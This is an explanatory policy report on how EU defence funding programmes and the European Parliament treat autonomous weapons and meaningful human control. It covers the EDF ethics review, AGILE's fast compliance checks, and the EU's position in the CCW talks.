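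The Commission answers these questions when it assesses proposals, partly through an ethics review, and a committee of member state representatives votes on the awards. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final ruling on what Article 10(6) means, and the cases that most need one may never reach it. A consortium has a reason to sue if it loses a grant, but not if it receives one for a doubtful weapon, and a campaign group would struggle to show that the award concerns it directly enough to bring a case. Turek recommends inviting EDF officials to international talks to explain how they apply the test of meaningful human control in practice.

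### Why the exclusion does not stop a weapon

The European Defence Fund rarely pays for a whole weapon. Under EU rules, it can cover all the costs of early research and design, but normally no more than 20% of the cost of a prototype and 80% of the cost of testing and certification. Bonuses, such as those for including small companies, can raise these limits. Governments and companies pay the rest.

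Partners can therefore split a weapon's development between an EU-funded project and a nationally funded one. The EDF might pay for an airframe, a navigation system and a control station at which an operator confirms each strike. Two of the governments involved could then pay the same companies to add a mode in which the aircraft attacks people without confirmation. The second project would receive no EU money, so Article 10(6) would not apply to it. The companies own what they developed in the first project, and the article places no conditions on what they do with it later.

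The Regulation also does not restrict exports of the finished weapon; it expressly leaves export policy to the member states. A company must notify the Commission before it transfers ownership of EDF results to most countries outside the EU, and it must repay the grant if the transfer harms European security interests or the Fund's objectives. These rules are meant to keep technology in Europe and apply regardless of how much human control the weapon allows.

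The exclusion may still influence design. A consortium that wants EDF money has a reason to include a reliable data link and a way to cancel attacks from the start, and an army that later buys the weapon will probably keep them. The effect is modest, though, and depends on companies wanting EDF money enough to meet its conditions. A large company with generous funding from a defence ministry can do without EDF money.

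### The exclusion in other EU defence programmes

EU lawmakers have since repeated the test in programmes for buying and producing weapons. EDIRPA, which ran from 2023 to 2025, subsidised joint purchases by at least three member states. ASAP helped companies produce more artillery ammunition and missiles over roughly the same period. AGILE, a programme for 2027, will give quick grants to small companies with new defence products.

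| Programme | What the EU pays for | Money | Excluded projects | Allowance for early warning and countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF, 2021–2027 | Joint research and development | €9.453 billion | "Development" of the weapons | Yes |
| EDIRPA, 2023–2025 | Joint purchases | €300 million | "Common procurement" of the weapons | No |
| ASAP, 2023–2025 | Production of ammunition and missiles | €500 million | Actions "related to the production" of the weapons | No |
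| AGILE, 2027 | Fast development and market entry | €115 million | "Development" of the weapons | Yes |

The figure for the EDF comes from the Regulation as amended in 2024 and includes €3.151 billion for research and €6.302 billion for development. The Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026), the text of the AGILE regulation that governments endorsed in July 2026, puts the Fund's budget at €7.3 billion and does not explain the difference.

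EDIRPA applied the test to finished weapons that governments wanted to buy, a stage closer to use in combat than the EDF covers. Its wording was also stricter because it made no allowance for countermeasures. This probably changed little in practice, since a system that shoots down missiles or drones does not strike humans and needs no allowance. The EU normally paid at most 15% of a contract's estimated value, or 20% in certain cases. Three governments that wanted an excluded weapon could still buy it without the subsidy.

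ASAP's wording was the broadest of the four, because an action "related to the production" of a weapon could include making one of its components. But the programme supported only artillery ammunition and missiles. Most shells don't select targets, so the exclusion could affect only a narrow group of products, such as missiles that search for targets after launch. The Council of the EU describes ASAP and EDIRPA as short-term emergency programmes, and both have expired.

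### AGILE and the speed of checks

AGILE is small, but of the four programmes, it is the most likely to support autonomous drones that armies will use soon. It aims to have products ready within one to three years, and its preamble singles out low-cost and software-based systems. Parliament's industry and defence committees backed it in June 2026, with AI and robotics among the technologies it should support (European Parliament, *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme*, 2026). The full Parliament approved it in October by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 12 October (Council of the EU, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation*, 2026).

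The exclusion in AGILE matches the one in the EDF almost word for word. It is numbered (ba) in the list of ineligible projects, so Parliament or the governments probably added it to the Commission's draft during negotiations. If so, the Commission left autonomous weapons out of its list in 2026, much as it had left them out of the EDF's articles in 2018.

Compliance checks are weaker under the AGILE regulation than under the EDF. Under the preamble, the Commission should avoid an "undue administrative burden" for applicants when it applies the exclusion, and the evaluation should not delay the programme. The Council of the EU's text also allows the Commission to award a grant after a preliminary evaluation, based on the applicant's own declaration that the project is eligible. The Commission should complete the full evaluation within four months of the application deadline. It cannot pay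 before then, and must end the agreement if the company does not qualify. These rules protect the EU's money reasonably well, but they don't guarantee a close look at how a weapon selects targets. AGILE has no counterpart to the EDF's separate ethics review.

AGILE also excludes "actions related to cluster munitions", weapons that scatter many bomblets over an area. Unlike the exclusion for autonomous weapons, this one has no test of human control, no restriction to strikes against people and no allowance for defence. EU lawmakers can therefore write a simple funding ban when they agree on one, and they chose to qualify the ban on autonomous weapons.

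### Larger programmes and the next budget

The largest source of money is SAFE, which offers governments up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases, more than fourteen times the combined budgets of the EDF, EDIRPA, ASAP and AGILE. The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), which subsidises joint investment and procurement, has €1.5 billion, according to the law firm Heuking's *New EDIP Regulation 2025/2643* (2026). SpaceWar reports that this money will be given as grants for 2025 to 2027.

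Article 10(6) applies to the EDF but not to SAFE or EDIP, which have their own regulations. A weapon that the EDF cannot support is therefore ineligible under SAFE or EDIP only if that programme's rules also exclude it. This matters most for SAFE, because its loans can pay for weapons in the quantities armies would take to war.

The European Parliament's *MEPs strike a deal to strengthen Europe’s defence readiness* (2026) lists the main aims of the Defence Readiness Omnibus as faster permits, simpler procurement and quicker investment, although the omnibus also affects the EDF. A December 2025 amendment had already let the Commission adapt its selection and award procedures for projects on disruptive technologies, without changing Article 10(6). The omnibus extends that freedom to all EDF calls, according to the Council of the EU. This affects how the Commission chooses among the proposals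 that Article 10(6) allows it to consider. Faster procedures could still leave officials less time to examine a weapon that is hard to assess.

The European Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for the EU's 2028–2034 budget, with about €131 billion for defence, security and space. *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026) presents AGILE as a possible "testbed" for parts of that fund. The Commission must report by July 2028 on how well AGILE has worked, including its award procedures, the participation of small companies and the uptake of their products, but the report does not have to cover the exclusion of autonomous weapons. If the new fund adopts AGILE's fast procedures, a company's own declaration could become the first check on human control for a budget many times the size of the European Defence Fund.

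## The ethics review of European Defence Fund proposals

Before the European Commission signs an EDF grant, the proposal must go through an ethics review as well as the eligibility check on autonomous weapons. Article 7 of the EDF Regulation requires projects to comply with EU, national and international law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and with the ethical principles that this law reflects. This requirement is much broader than Article 10(6), which excludes only products and technologies that international law prohibits and certain autonomous weapons that attack people. In the ethics review, the Commission can also question the design of a decision-support system or of a munition that attacks only radars.

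### From self-assessment to grant agreement

Suppose companies from three member states want EDF funding for an armed robot vehicle that escorts supply convoys. The robot navigates by itself, and its software labels whatever its cameras pick up. A remote operator approves each shot at a person or vehicle, but the robot can fire at approaching drones without approval.

The companies first fill in a table of ethics issues, ranging from embryo research and animal experiments to personal data and AI. For each issue where they answer yes, they must describe it, explain how they will deal with it and attach any permits they already have. These answers form the ethics self-assessment. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) gives the instructions, and is also used for civilian programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

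Commission officials then screen the proposal with the help of independent experts. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) lists three possible outcomes. A proposal with ethics clearance can go ahead, and one with conditional clearance can go ahead on certain terms. A proposal without clearance goes to an ethics assessment, in which the Commission and its experts examine it in more depth.

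Under Article 7, the Commission must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable. If the project goes ahead, the grant agreement must set out the conditions for any ethically sensitive work. For the convoy robot, the Commission might require trials to show that the operator has enough time to judge each target. It might also require an ethics adviser, an option the guidance mentions. The companies must obtain any approval they need from ethics committees or data protection authorities before they start the relevant work, such as filming soldiers during a trial.

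The self-assessment also becomes part of the grant agreement. If the companies promise that an operator will approve every shot at a person, that promise may become a binding obligation, and the Commission can later verify it through an ethics check, a review or an audit. Companies therefore have some reason not to promise more than they can deliver.

The guidance requires the full assessment for every project that uses human embryos or embryonic stem cells, but it has no equivalent rule for AI in weapons. The Commission could therefore clear the convoy robot at screening, but not a medical project that uses an established line of embryonic stem cells.

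### What applicants must answer about AI

All applicants whose projects involve AI must explain its risks and limitations, how they will avoid bias and how they will protect fundamental rights. The four questions below are the most closely related to targeting and are more demanding. The first applies to EDF and Horizon Europe projects, and the other three apply only to EDF projects that use AI in a weapon.

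| Question | What applicants must explain | What they must document |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI interact with, replace or influence human decision-making? | How people will keep "meaningful control" over the most important parts of the decision, and how those affected will learn of the AI's role | Information sheets, if relevant |
| Which functions of the weapon are automated or autonomous? | Why the project needs them, and how people will keep meaningful control | A detailed overview of the automated functions |
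| Could the AI make the weapon indiscriminate? | The same | The automated navigation and its ability to tell targets apart |
| Does the design allow an autonomous mode for self-protection, and can it reliably distinguish threats from non-targets? | The same | How a possible "ethics algorithmic assessment" will work |

These questions cover more than Article 10(6)'s exclusion of autonomous weapons. The convoy robot's anti-drone mode is probably eligible for funding as a defensive countermeasure, but the companies must still justify it and explain how people will control it. They must also explain how people will control weapons that attack only equipment. Turek points out that the principles behind the review resemble those many governments want for autonomous weapons in general, such as human control, traceability and accountability.

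The guidance sets no numerical thresholds. Applicants do not have to show that a robot mislabels less than a certain share of civilians, or that its operator has a minimum number of seconds to cancel a shot. The Commission accepts oversight with a human in the loop, on the loop or "in command", so a weapon that fires unless someone stops it can satisfy the oversight principle. The experts judge case by case whether the control is meaningful.

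Much of the guidance comes from civilian AI ethics and fits weapons badly. It lists AI that risks physically harming people as "inherently problematic", which would cover almost any weapon that uses AI. It also calls for informing people affected by a decision about the role of AI. If a decision-support system recommends attacking a building, those people include the ones inside, and no army will inform them. Applicants and experts have to work out for themselves which of these principles they can take literally.

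The guidance also doesn't require EDF applicants to say whether their AI could do social harm, such as mass surveillance, through "plausible alternative uses". Only Horizon Europe applicants must answer this question, though it would suit military AI. However, a separate section on the misuse of results covers all EU programmes. The guidance dates from July 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and its AI section has no question specifically about general-purpose models.

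### What the screening figures show

The Commission screened 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls, and six of them (about 4%) went on to the second stage, an ethics assessment, according to its interim evaluation.

The figures suggest that officials and experts do not clear everything at screening, but they don't show how strict the review is. There may be few assessments because companies avoid doubtful designs, which is plausible because they know the rules in advance and the Commission writes the call topics with national experts. The experts may also accept weak answers. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider would need to know how many of the other 136 proposals received only conditional clearance, whether any of the six assessments concerned AI, and how the six assessments ended. The evaluation reports the results in a six-sentence text box that includes none of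 this information.

It is also unclear which proposals the figure of 142 covers. The Commission screened little more than a quarter of the 514 proposals it received under these calls, presumably because most of the rest had no chance of funding. But it funded 162 projects, 20 more than it screened, although Article 7 requires screening before the Commission signs a grant. Some proposals may have raised none of the listed issues and so had no self-assessment to screen.

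The number may be wrong. Brunet (2024), in *The European Defence Fund: The Opaque Use of Public Funds*, reports 142 proposals submitted under the 2021 call alone. The European Commission's report to Parliament on the evaluation (2025) gives 140. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but a breakdown by year would show whether it is.

Even less information is available on rejections. Özlem Demirel, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in June 2023 whether it had ever found a project ethically unacceptable. According to Brunet, the Commission replied in April 2024 that it had not rejected any of the proposals with conditional clearance. This is unsurprising, since conditional clearance means the experts saw a way for the project to go ahead. The reply does not cover what happened to the proposals that went to assessment.

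The Commission has confirmed that at least one project, EPIIC, has ethics conditions. EPIIC has €75 million in EU funding and is developing cockpit technology for fighter pilots who will also supervise drones. The Commission told Parliament that the project includes ethics "recommendations and conditions", that its AI will follow the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, and that pilots will always supervise the aircraft under their responsibility. However, a pilot who supervises several drones in combat may have little time for each one, and Brunet's summary of the reply does not explain how the conditions address this.

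In its evaluation, the European Commission notes that some smaller companies reported unexpected costs when their proposals went through ethics screening and assessment. The review therefore has some practical effect on applicants, although the costs do not show whether it made any weapon safer. The published count stops with the 2023 calls, so it leaves out the 2024 calls, which attracted nearly 300 proposals.

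### Reliance on the applicants' own account

Brunet wrote the report for the Centre Delàs, a peace research institute in Barcelona, in collaboration with the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT). Both organisations oppose EU funding for the arms industry, so a stricter ethics review would not remove their main objection, but some of their criticisms of the procedure are sound.

Brunet exaggerates in calling the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise", since applicants must give detailed explanations. The more serious objection is that outside experts can hardly reach a different view of a project if they can rely only on what the applicant declares. The experts can compare the self-assessment with the rest of the proposal, but the same companies wrote both. If the convoy robot's designers overestimate how well their software recognises civilians, the error will probably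 appear in both.

Some reliance on applicants is unavoidable, because at this stage there is often no prototype to test. The Commission could make up for this by testing applicants' claims once a prototype exists. The guidance allows later checks, but Article 7 does not require them.

Brunet argues that independent non-military experts and civilian ethics committees should examine all AI systems in EDF projects. The security rules make this difficult because everyone who evaluates proposals must have a security clearance from their national authorities. The Commission's project officers complain that this requirement excludes good candidates, such as former defence staff who now work freelance. A philosopher or human rights lawyer without a clearance faces the same obstacle.

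### Secret experts and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commission employed 223 different experts to do technical, financial and ethics work on the 2021 to 2023 calls. It normally publishes the names of experts who evaluate EU proposals, but Article 26 of the Regulation forbids this for the EDF. The same article lets the Commission recruit from defence ministries and arms companies as well as universities. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether someone who reviewed the ethics of a weapon previously worked for its manufacturer.

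In November 2023 Emily O'Reilly, who investigated complaints about EU institutions as European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into how the Commission prevents such conflicts of interest. Her December 2024 *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts* describes a system that worked reasonably well when experts disclosed their interests. Of about 300 candidates, 52 declared an actual or potential conflict. For the 2021 calls, the Commission reassigned two ethics reviewers because of conflicts. The Ombudsman's staff examined nine internal notes on declared conflicts. In every case the Commission had removed the expert from at least the proposal concerned, but only two notes recorded a systematic assessment.

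The system was much weaker when experts disclosed nothing. The Commission compared their CVs with the list of applicants and sometimes searched online, but it did not systematically ask about shareholdings or family ties. It could have missed that an ethics reviewer's spouse worked for an applicant. The Commission had the right to audit experts but had not done so when it replied to the inquiry. Before closing the case, O'Reilly suggested a standard template for assessing conflicts and a detailed declaration of interests, which the Commission already required from some other outside experts.

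The Commission replied that its EDF procedures were already stricter than those of other EU programmes, but it accepted the suggestions. In *Information from the Commission regarding the suggestions for improvement*, it promised to ask candidates about family links to the defence industry and direct investments in defence companies, but not the amounts invested. Its software would then compare the answers with the list of applicants. In July 2025, O'Reilly's successor, Anjinho (2025), thanked the Commission for its "genuine efforts".

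These changes should make it harder for a biased expert to judge a proposal, although they still depend partly on honest answers. The inquiry did not examine whether the experts reached the right conclusions about the weapons.

### "As transparent as possible"

Article 7 requires the Commission to make its ethics procedures "as transparent as possible". ENAAT tested this requirement in May 2024 by requesting all documents on how the Commission had reviewed the legal and ethical compliance of the 101 projects funded under the 2021 and 2022 calls, and on the procedures it had used. The request was published as *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*.

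According to Brunet, the Commission identified only four documents: a guide for applicants, two guidance notes on the law of armed conflict and a description of the Fund's evaluation method. None was a review of an individual project. The guide was already public, and the Commission refused to release the other three because disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making.

ENAAT appealed in June, arguing that the public had an overriding interest in knowing whether the EU was developing new weapons lawfully, and that the responsible commissioner, Thierry Breton, had promised Parliament the greatest possible transparency. On 1 August 2024 the Commission adopted decision C(2024)5680 on the appeal. Brunet reports that its Secretariat-General accepted ENAAT's arguments and made the defence department release all three documents. Brunet describes them as little more than lists of treaties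 and references, without minimum requirements for an ethics assessment.

The Commission has good reasons to keep some information secret. A full ethics report on the convoy robot might reveal when its sensors fail, which would help an enemy. The Regulation itself bans publishing experts' names, so the Commission does not breach its duty of transparency by withholding them. But it must still be as transparent as possible about the remaining information. It could publish how many proposals received each outcome, how many involved AI in weapons, and what kinds of conditions it imposed, without naming a project or an expert, but it has fallen short of that standard. It also released the guidance notes only after an appeal, although by Brunet's description they contained little that needed protection.

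Future reports may contain even less about the ethics procedures. Article 29 required the interim evaluation to cover them, but the Regulation does not list them among the topics for the final evaluation, due by the end of 2031. None of the indicators for the Fund's regular monitoring concerns ethics either. The European Commission's July 2025 proposal for a European Competitiveness Fund would repeal the EDF Regulation, including Article 7.

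### After the grant ends

EDF projects last about three years on average. During that time the companies report to the Commission, which can withhold payments if they do not do the agreed work. After the last payment, the Commission has much less influence over them.

The guidance requires applicants to look beyond the end of the project, assessing ethical risks in the development, deployment and post-deployment phases and planning how to reduce them. For the convoy robot, they might consider what happens if an army sends it into a town, where it will encounter far more civilians than on a supply route. But the assessment is the manufacturer's forecast. The manufacturer's grant agreement does not bind the army that later uses the robot, and Article 7 gives the Commission no say in how the army uses it.

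The European Commission may not know what became of a funded product. In its evaluation, it acknowledges that it has agreed to security arrangements under which it does not automatically see a project's documents and results. Its project officers described the lack of access as a considerable challenge, and the Commission also has difficulty tracking results after a project ends. The lack of access also weakens ethics checks during the project, because an official cannot compare a promise about human control with a design they are not allowed to see.

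Ukraine is using the results of two EU-funded military AI projects, according to the European Commission's 2025 report to Parliament. The first, iMUGS, developed autonomous functions for an existing vehicle, which now clears minefields, evacuates casualties and carries supplies in Ukraine. It is unclear from the report whether the vehicle uses those functions there. The second, AI4DEF, developed software for autonomous surveillance and threat recognition, and Ukrainian forces are using it.

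Neither project shows how well Article 7 works. iMUGS was funded by the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, a precursor of the EDF. AI4DEF probably was too, since the same report states that no EDF project had yet finished. Article 36 of the EDF Regulation keeps the older programmes' rules in force for their projects and the results.

Still, the two products help show what an ethics condition could achieve once a product is in service. Software that recognises threats is not necessarily part of a weapon, so the questions about AI in weapons might not apply to a project like AI4DEF, but the applicants would have to explain how people keep meaningful control over decisions that the software influences. The Commission might then require the software to display how confident it is in each label. The company could build this feature into the product, and it would remain there when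 the product went to Ukraine, until someone changed the software.

A condition on use would be much harder to maintain. If the Commission wanted an analyst to check each label against a second source before anyone ordered an attack, it could make the company write this into the manual but could not make Ukrainian officers follow it. Nor could it stop an army that bought a vehicle like the one in iMUGS to evacuate casualties from later mounting a gun on it. Article 7 does not require companies to pass ethics conditions on to their customers. A government could choose to write similar conditions into a purchase contract or an export licence.

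In December 2025 an amendment opened the Fund to Ukraine as an associated country. Ukrainian companies that receive grants will therefore have to complete the ethics self-assessment. Some of them may already be supplying weapons to the front, and the grant agreements will not bind the brigades that use those weapons.

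## Parliament's resolutions and the EU's position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The European Parliament has repeatedly asked for rules that would bind armies as well as the companies that receive EU grants. It did so in detail in a resolution on AI and international law, which passed on 20 January 2021 by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. The rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through Parliament, was Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the far-right Identity and Democracy (ID) group.

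### What Parliament asked for in 2021

Parliament wanted all military AI to be under meaningful human control, so that a person could correct, halt or disable it at any time. *Artificial intelligence*, Parliament's official summary of the resolution, lists the situations members had in mind, including unforeseen behaviour, cyberattacks and third parties getting hold of the technology.

This demand covers weapons and also software that orders spare parts, and it addresses loss of control more directly than the EU's funding exclusions do. It would be hard to meet in full. Radio signals often cannot reach an underwater drone, for example, so nobody can correct it at every moment. Armed forces would have to give up such systems or argue that a fallback, such as surfacing after a fixed time, is enough.

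An off switch also helps little with targeting if the operator sees no reason to use it. In *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle*, the legal affairs committee's report to the full Parliament, Lebreton (2021) wrote that operators must also fully understand the situation and be able to notice when circumstances change, and that the system itself must be predictable and reliable. The committee also warned against human decisions based entirely on machine-generated data, profiles and recommendations, which is the main danger of decision-support systems. It wanted an independent authority to audit high-risk AI regularly, including AI used by armed forces, but no EU rule gives an outside body that power over an army.

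Parliament held that autonomous decision-making does not absolve people of responsibility, and that it must be possible to identify the person responsible for a decision. The committee's text made states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible even for a system's accidental effects, which is a much larger step for individuals than for states. In *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (N° 2748)*, a report for the French National Assembly, Pribetich (2026) points out that criminal responsibility usually depends on showing a particular person's intention, negligence or fault. This is harder to show when an attack results from several technical systems and several layers of supervision. Applying Parliament's principle would therefore require detailed records of who approved what, and the committee did call for audit and traceability.

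Parliament's most political demands were about weapons. It called on EU governments to adopt a common position that would prevent the development, production and use of lethal autonomous weapons capable of attacking without meaningful human control. It also wanted international negotiations to prohibit these weapons and an EU-wide strategy against them. The committee's text covers that strategy in one sentence, which includes no measures, budget or deadline.

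Some of the committee's other proposals were more concrete. A state that used autonomous weapons would have to set out in advance when they may be used and how their use is authorised, in documents open to the public or at least to its national parliament. This would take little effort and would not require agreement on a definition of human control. The committee also wanted to add these weapons to the arms covered by the Arms Trade Treaty, and to ban making them look human, so that nobody mistakes a robot for a person.

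Under the committee's requirements, military AI would have to distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise when a fighter surrenders, but it must not take autonomous decisions involving distinction, proportionality or precaution. These requirements are compatible if the software supplies information and a person draws the conclusion. The committee said explicitly that a human must always assess proportionality.

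### A smaller majority than in 2018

Parliament had taken a simpler position in its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), adopted on 12 September by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Six political groups sponsored it, ranging from the left to the Eurosceptic EFDD group on the right. The share in favour fell from 82%, as reported in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018), to 53% in 2021.

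Parliament's main demands hardly changed between 2018 and 2021. In 2018 members called for a common position that ensures meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, including during deployment, and they wanted it before a CCW meeting that November. They also called for negotiations on "a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems". In *Heed the European Parliament's Call*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged governments to act on this passage. The 2021 resolution repeated the call for a ban and added general principles for other military AI.

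The resolution also added conditions under which armies could use autonomous weapons, and it lost support as a result. The centre-left S&D Group voted against the resolution because it believed the text crossed "a clear red line" on human control. Marcos Ros Sempere, who followed the text for the group, accused the ID group and the conservatives of trying to blur Parliament's earlier support for a complete ban.

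The criticism has some basis in the wording. The committee defined lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that lack meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets, and called for a ban on them. But it also declared that states should use lethal autonomous weapons only as a last resort, and that such weapons are lawful only under strict human control. These positions conflict, because a weapon that by definition lacks meaningful human control cannot also be under strict human control. Parliament's summary of the final resolution also includes both the ban and the "last resort" wording. A government that wanted to keep an autonomous weapon could cite that wording and ignore the ban.

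The drafters may have used one term for two kinds of weapon. If so, Parliament wanted to ban weapons that nobody supervises and to restrict those that a person can stop or take over. The committee's text supports this reading, since it calls for a ban "without any exception" on systems entirely outside human control. The defence publisher Janes also quotes Lebreton as saying that AI "must always remain a tool used only to assist decision-making", so he was not arguing for machines that decide alone. The resolution was probably less permissive than its critics feared, but it was less clear than the 2018 resolution.

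The vote is a poor measure of members' views on weapons because the resolution also covered courts, hospitals, social scoring and self-driving vehicles. In its statement, the S&D group objected just as firmly to the passages on facial recognition, because it wanted a moratorium and the text contained only a request for the Commission to assess one. A member could have voted against the resolution over facial recognition alone.

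A few members wanted much broader restrictions. Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2013(INI)* (2020) includes a proposal by Wallace, an Irish left-wing member, to call on the UN to ban all military use of AI, which would have covered logistics and mine clearance as well as weapons. The committee instead welcomed AI for training, soldiers' health, demining and defence against swarms of drones.

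### What a resolution can achieve

Parliament's resolutions on military AI create no legal duties for governments, armies or companies, so nobody can sue to enforce them. A later Parliament can also take a different view.

Some resolutions oblige the European Commission to respond. Under Article 225 TFEU, a majority of all members can ask the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. Parliament used this power in 2017 to request rules on robots, as The Register's *MEPs in 'urgent' call for new laws on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2017) reported. The European Parliament's procedure file classes the 2021 resolution as an ordinary own-initiative resolution, a form Parliament uses to state its opinion, although its 364 votes were more than half of the 705 seats and would have been enough for an Article 225 request. The Commission sent a written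 response on 9 July 2021, almost six months after the vote.

A formal request would have done little about weapons, because the Commission cannot propose legislation on the common foreign and security policy. Parliament therefore addressed its main demands to the member states, the Council and the High Representative, who conducts EU foreign policy. Article 36 TEU requires the High Representative to consult Parliament on the main choices in this area and to ensure that its views are "duly taken into consideration", but the 27 national governments may still disagree with those views.

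### What became of the demands

| What Parliament or its committee wanted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A common EU legal framework for AI that includes military use | The AI Act excludes exclusively military AI |
| No EDF money for autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | The EDF Regulation contains an exclusion, with narrower wording |
| A common position of EU governments on autonomous weapons | Not adopted |
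| Arms export rules that take full account of AI-based weapons | Governments revised their criteria in 2025 without mentioning AI |
| Independent audits of high-risk military AI | No EU body has this power |
| A binding international instrument | CCW parties will develop an instrument by 2028, with its legal force undecided |

Parliament obtained the funding exclusion through its power to legislate, not through the resolution. Its negotiators had already agreed the EDF text with the Council when Lebreton's committee welcomed the deal in its report. In the same paragraph, members restated that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control should receive no EDF money at all, which suggests they knew the agreed wording was narrower.

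Parliament's clearest defeat was over the AI Act. The committee had complained that the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI did not address military uses, and it wanted common definitions and ethical principles that covered them. Three months after the resolution, the Commission proposed a law that excluded military AI. Parliament was one of the two institutions that adopted the final Act, so it accepted an outcome it had argued against in 2021.

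Parliament has returned to the subject in 2026, mainly through research and debate. A committee held a workshop on human control in July, and on 28 September Parliament's department for external policies published a study of military AI and human rights. According to Pitsilloudis (2026), writing in Greek for the Cyprus News Agency, the study identifies challenges for human control, accountability and human rights protection, and proposes stronger oversight at EU level. These proposals have even less formal weight than a resolution, but members can turn them into amendments when they next legislate on defence programmes.

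On 12 November 2026, days before governments met in Geneva, Parliament adopted another resolution on AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. It mainly concerns AI in EU institutions, public administration and democratic life. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that members opposed purely automated political decisions and called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. As in 2021, Parliament held that a person must answer for important decisions, but this resolution does not amount to a position on autonomous weapons.

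### How consensus works in Geneva

The international rule Parliament wants would most likely come from the CCW, which Lebreton's committee called the relevant forum. The 1980 convention consists of a general framework and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would normally be another protocol.

The parties decide by consensus, without a vote, so a single state can block any text by objecting. This includes protocols, even though an adopted protocol binds only the parties that separately consent to it.

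Since 2017 a group of governmental experts has done most of the work on autonomous weapons. Its chair keeps a "rolling text", a draft that changes as governments comment on it. Pribetich considers the version of 12 May 2025 a substantial basis for negotiation, with options for prohibitions, regulation and control. In September 2025 several states supported continuing from that text. But the experts had a mandate only to discuss the elements of an instrument, so starting treaty negotiations required a new decision by the parties.

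Supporters of the CCW accept its slowness because the main military powers take part. Pribetich argues that a text needs broad support to have a real effect on military doctrine and arms policy. A treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the largest arms producers. But he also argues that a treaty with enough members can influence states that have not joined, because it changes what industry makes and what diplomats consider acceptable.

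The conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are the usual models for that second approach. Their supporters negotiated them outside the CCW, without the states that objected. Both contain clear bans, but Russia and the United States never joined either. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mines convention because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW could face the same problem, since the EU countries closest to Russia would have the strongest reasons to stay out or leave.

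The UN General Assembly offers a third route. It votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions do not bind governments. Pribetich sees a growing coalition from several regions in favour of negotiations in the Assembly's recent votes. The Assembly has also opened a separate discussion of military AI in general. Under its resolution 80/58, governments and other participants held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, draws on the organisation's research into automated tools that Israel has used in Gaza, some of which use AI. Decision-support systems like these are not weapons, so even a strong CCW protocol on autonomous weapons might not cover them. The exchanges were not negotiations, but they could eventually lead to rules that cover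 such systems.

### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Many governments that want new rules favour a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Cottier (2023), a Swiss member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, recommended a version of this approach in a report for the Assembly, which is not an EU body. He presented it as a middle course between a complete ban and no regulation. Under his proposal, states would recognise that weapons which select and kill targets without any meaningful human control can never comply with humanitarian and human rights law.

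An unsupervised drone that searches a city for people to attack would belong in the banned tier. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would probably belong in the regulated tier, and its crew might have to limit where and for how long it operates and watch for approaching civilian aircraft. This two-tier approach appeals to governments that already rely on automated air defence and would not sign a ban on all autonomous weapons.

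The line between the tiers is hard to draw. Taken literally, autonomy includes landmines and simple traps, since both can kill without a person acting at that moment. Pribetich proposes considering several features together. A system is most worrying if nobody assesses the situation when it attacks, its behaviour is unpredictable because it analyses its surroundings as it operates, and investigators cannot trace the decision afterwards.

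France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts, within a strict framework, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. Pribetich finds this distinction too formal. He warns that once a treaty fixes a threshold, states will have an incentive to build weapons just below it that they can quickly switch to greater autonomy in a war. He compares this, with reservations, to countries that stay just short of a nuclear weapon. Compliance would be harder to verify than in the nuclear case, because inspectors can look for enriched uranium but would have trouble finding a disabled software function.

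He proposes instead to drop the search for a technical definition and ask whether human control is real and whether the person exercising it can be identified. Yann Hwang, a former French representative in the expert group, told him that definitions had been a sticking point in the talks. His test would avoid some of that argument, but governments would still have to agree on how much control is enough. The EU has already put "meaningful human control" into its funding law without settling that question. This was easier because the Commission decides on each grant, whereas under a treaty each state would apply the test to its own weapons.

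### One EU statement, many national positions

EU countries take part in the CCW as individual parties, and the EU's diplomats also read out joint statements. In August 2018, for example, they delivered one to the expert group on behalf of all EU members. Candidate countries, including Turkey and Serbia, associated themselves with the statement, which the EU's diplomatic service published as *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (EEAS, 2018).

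The EU can make a joint statement only on points that all its governments accept. They agree that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people should remain in control of the use of force, but they disagree on whether this requires a new treaty. Joint statements leave out that question, so they can make the EU look more united than it is.

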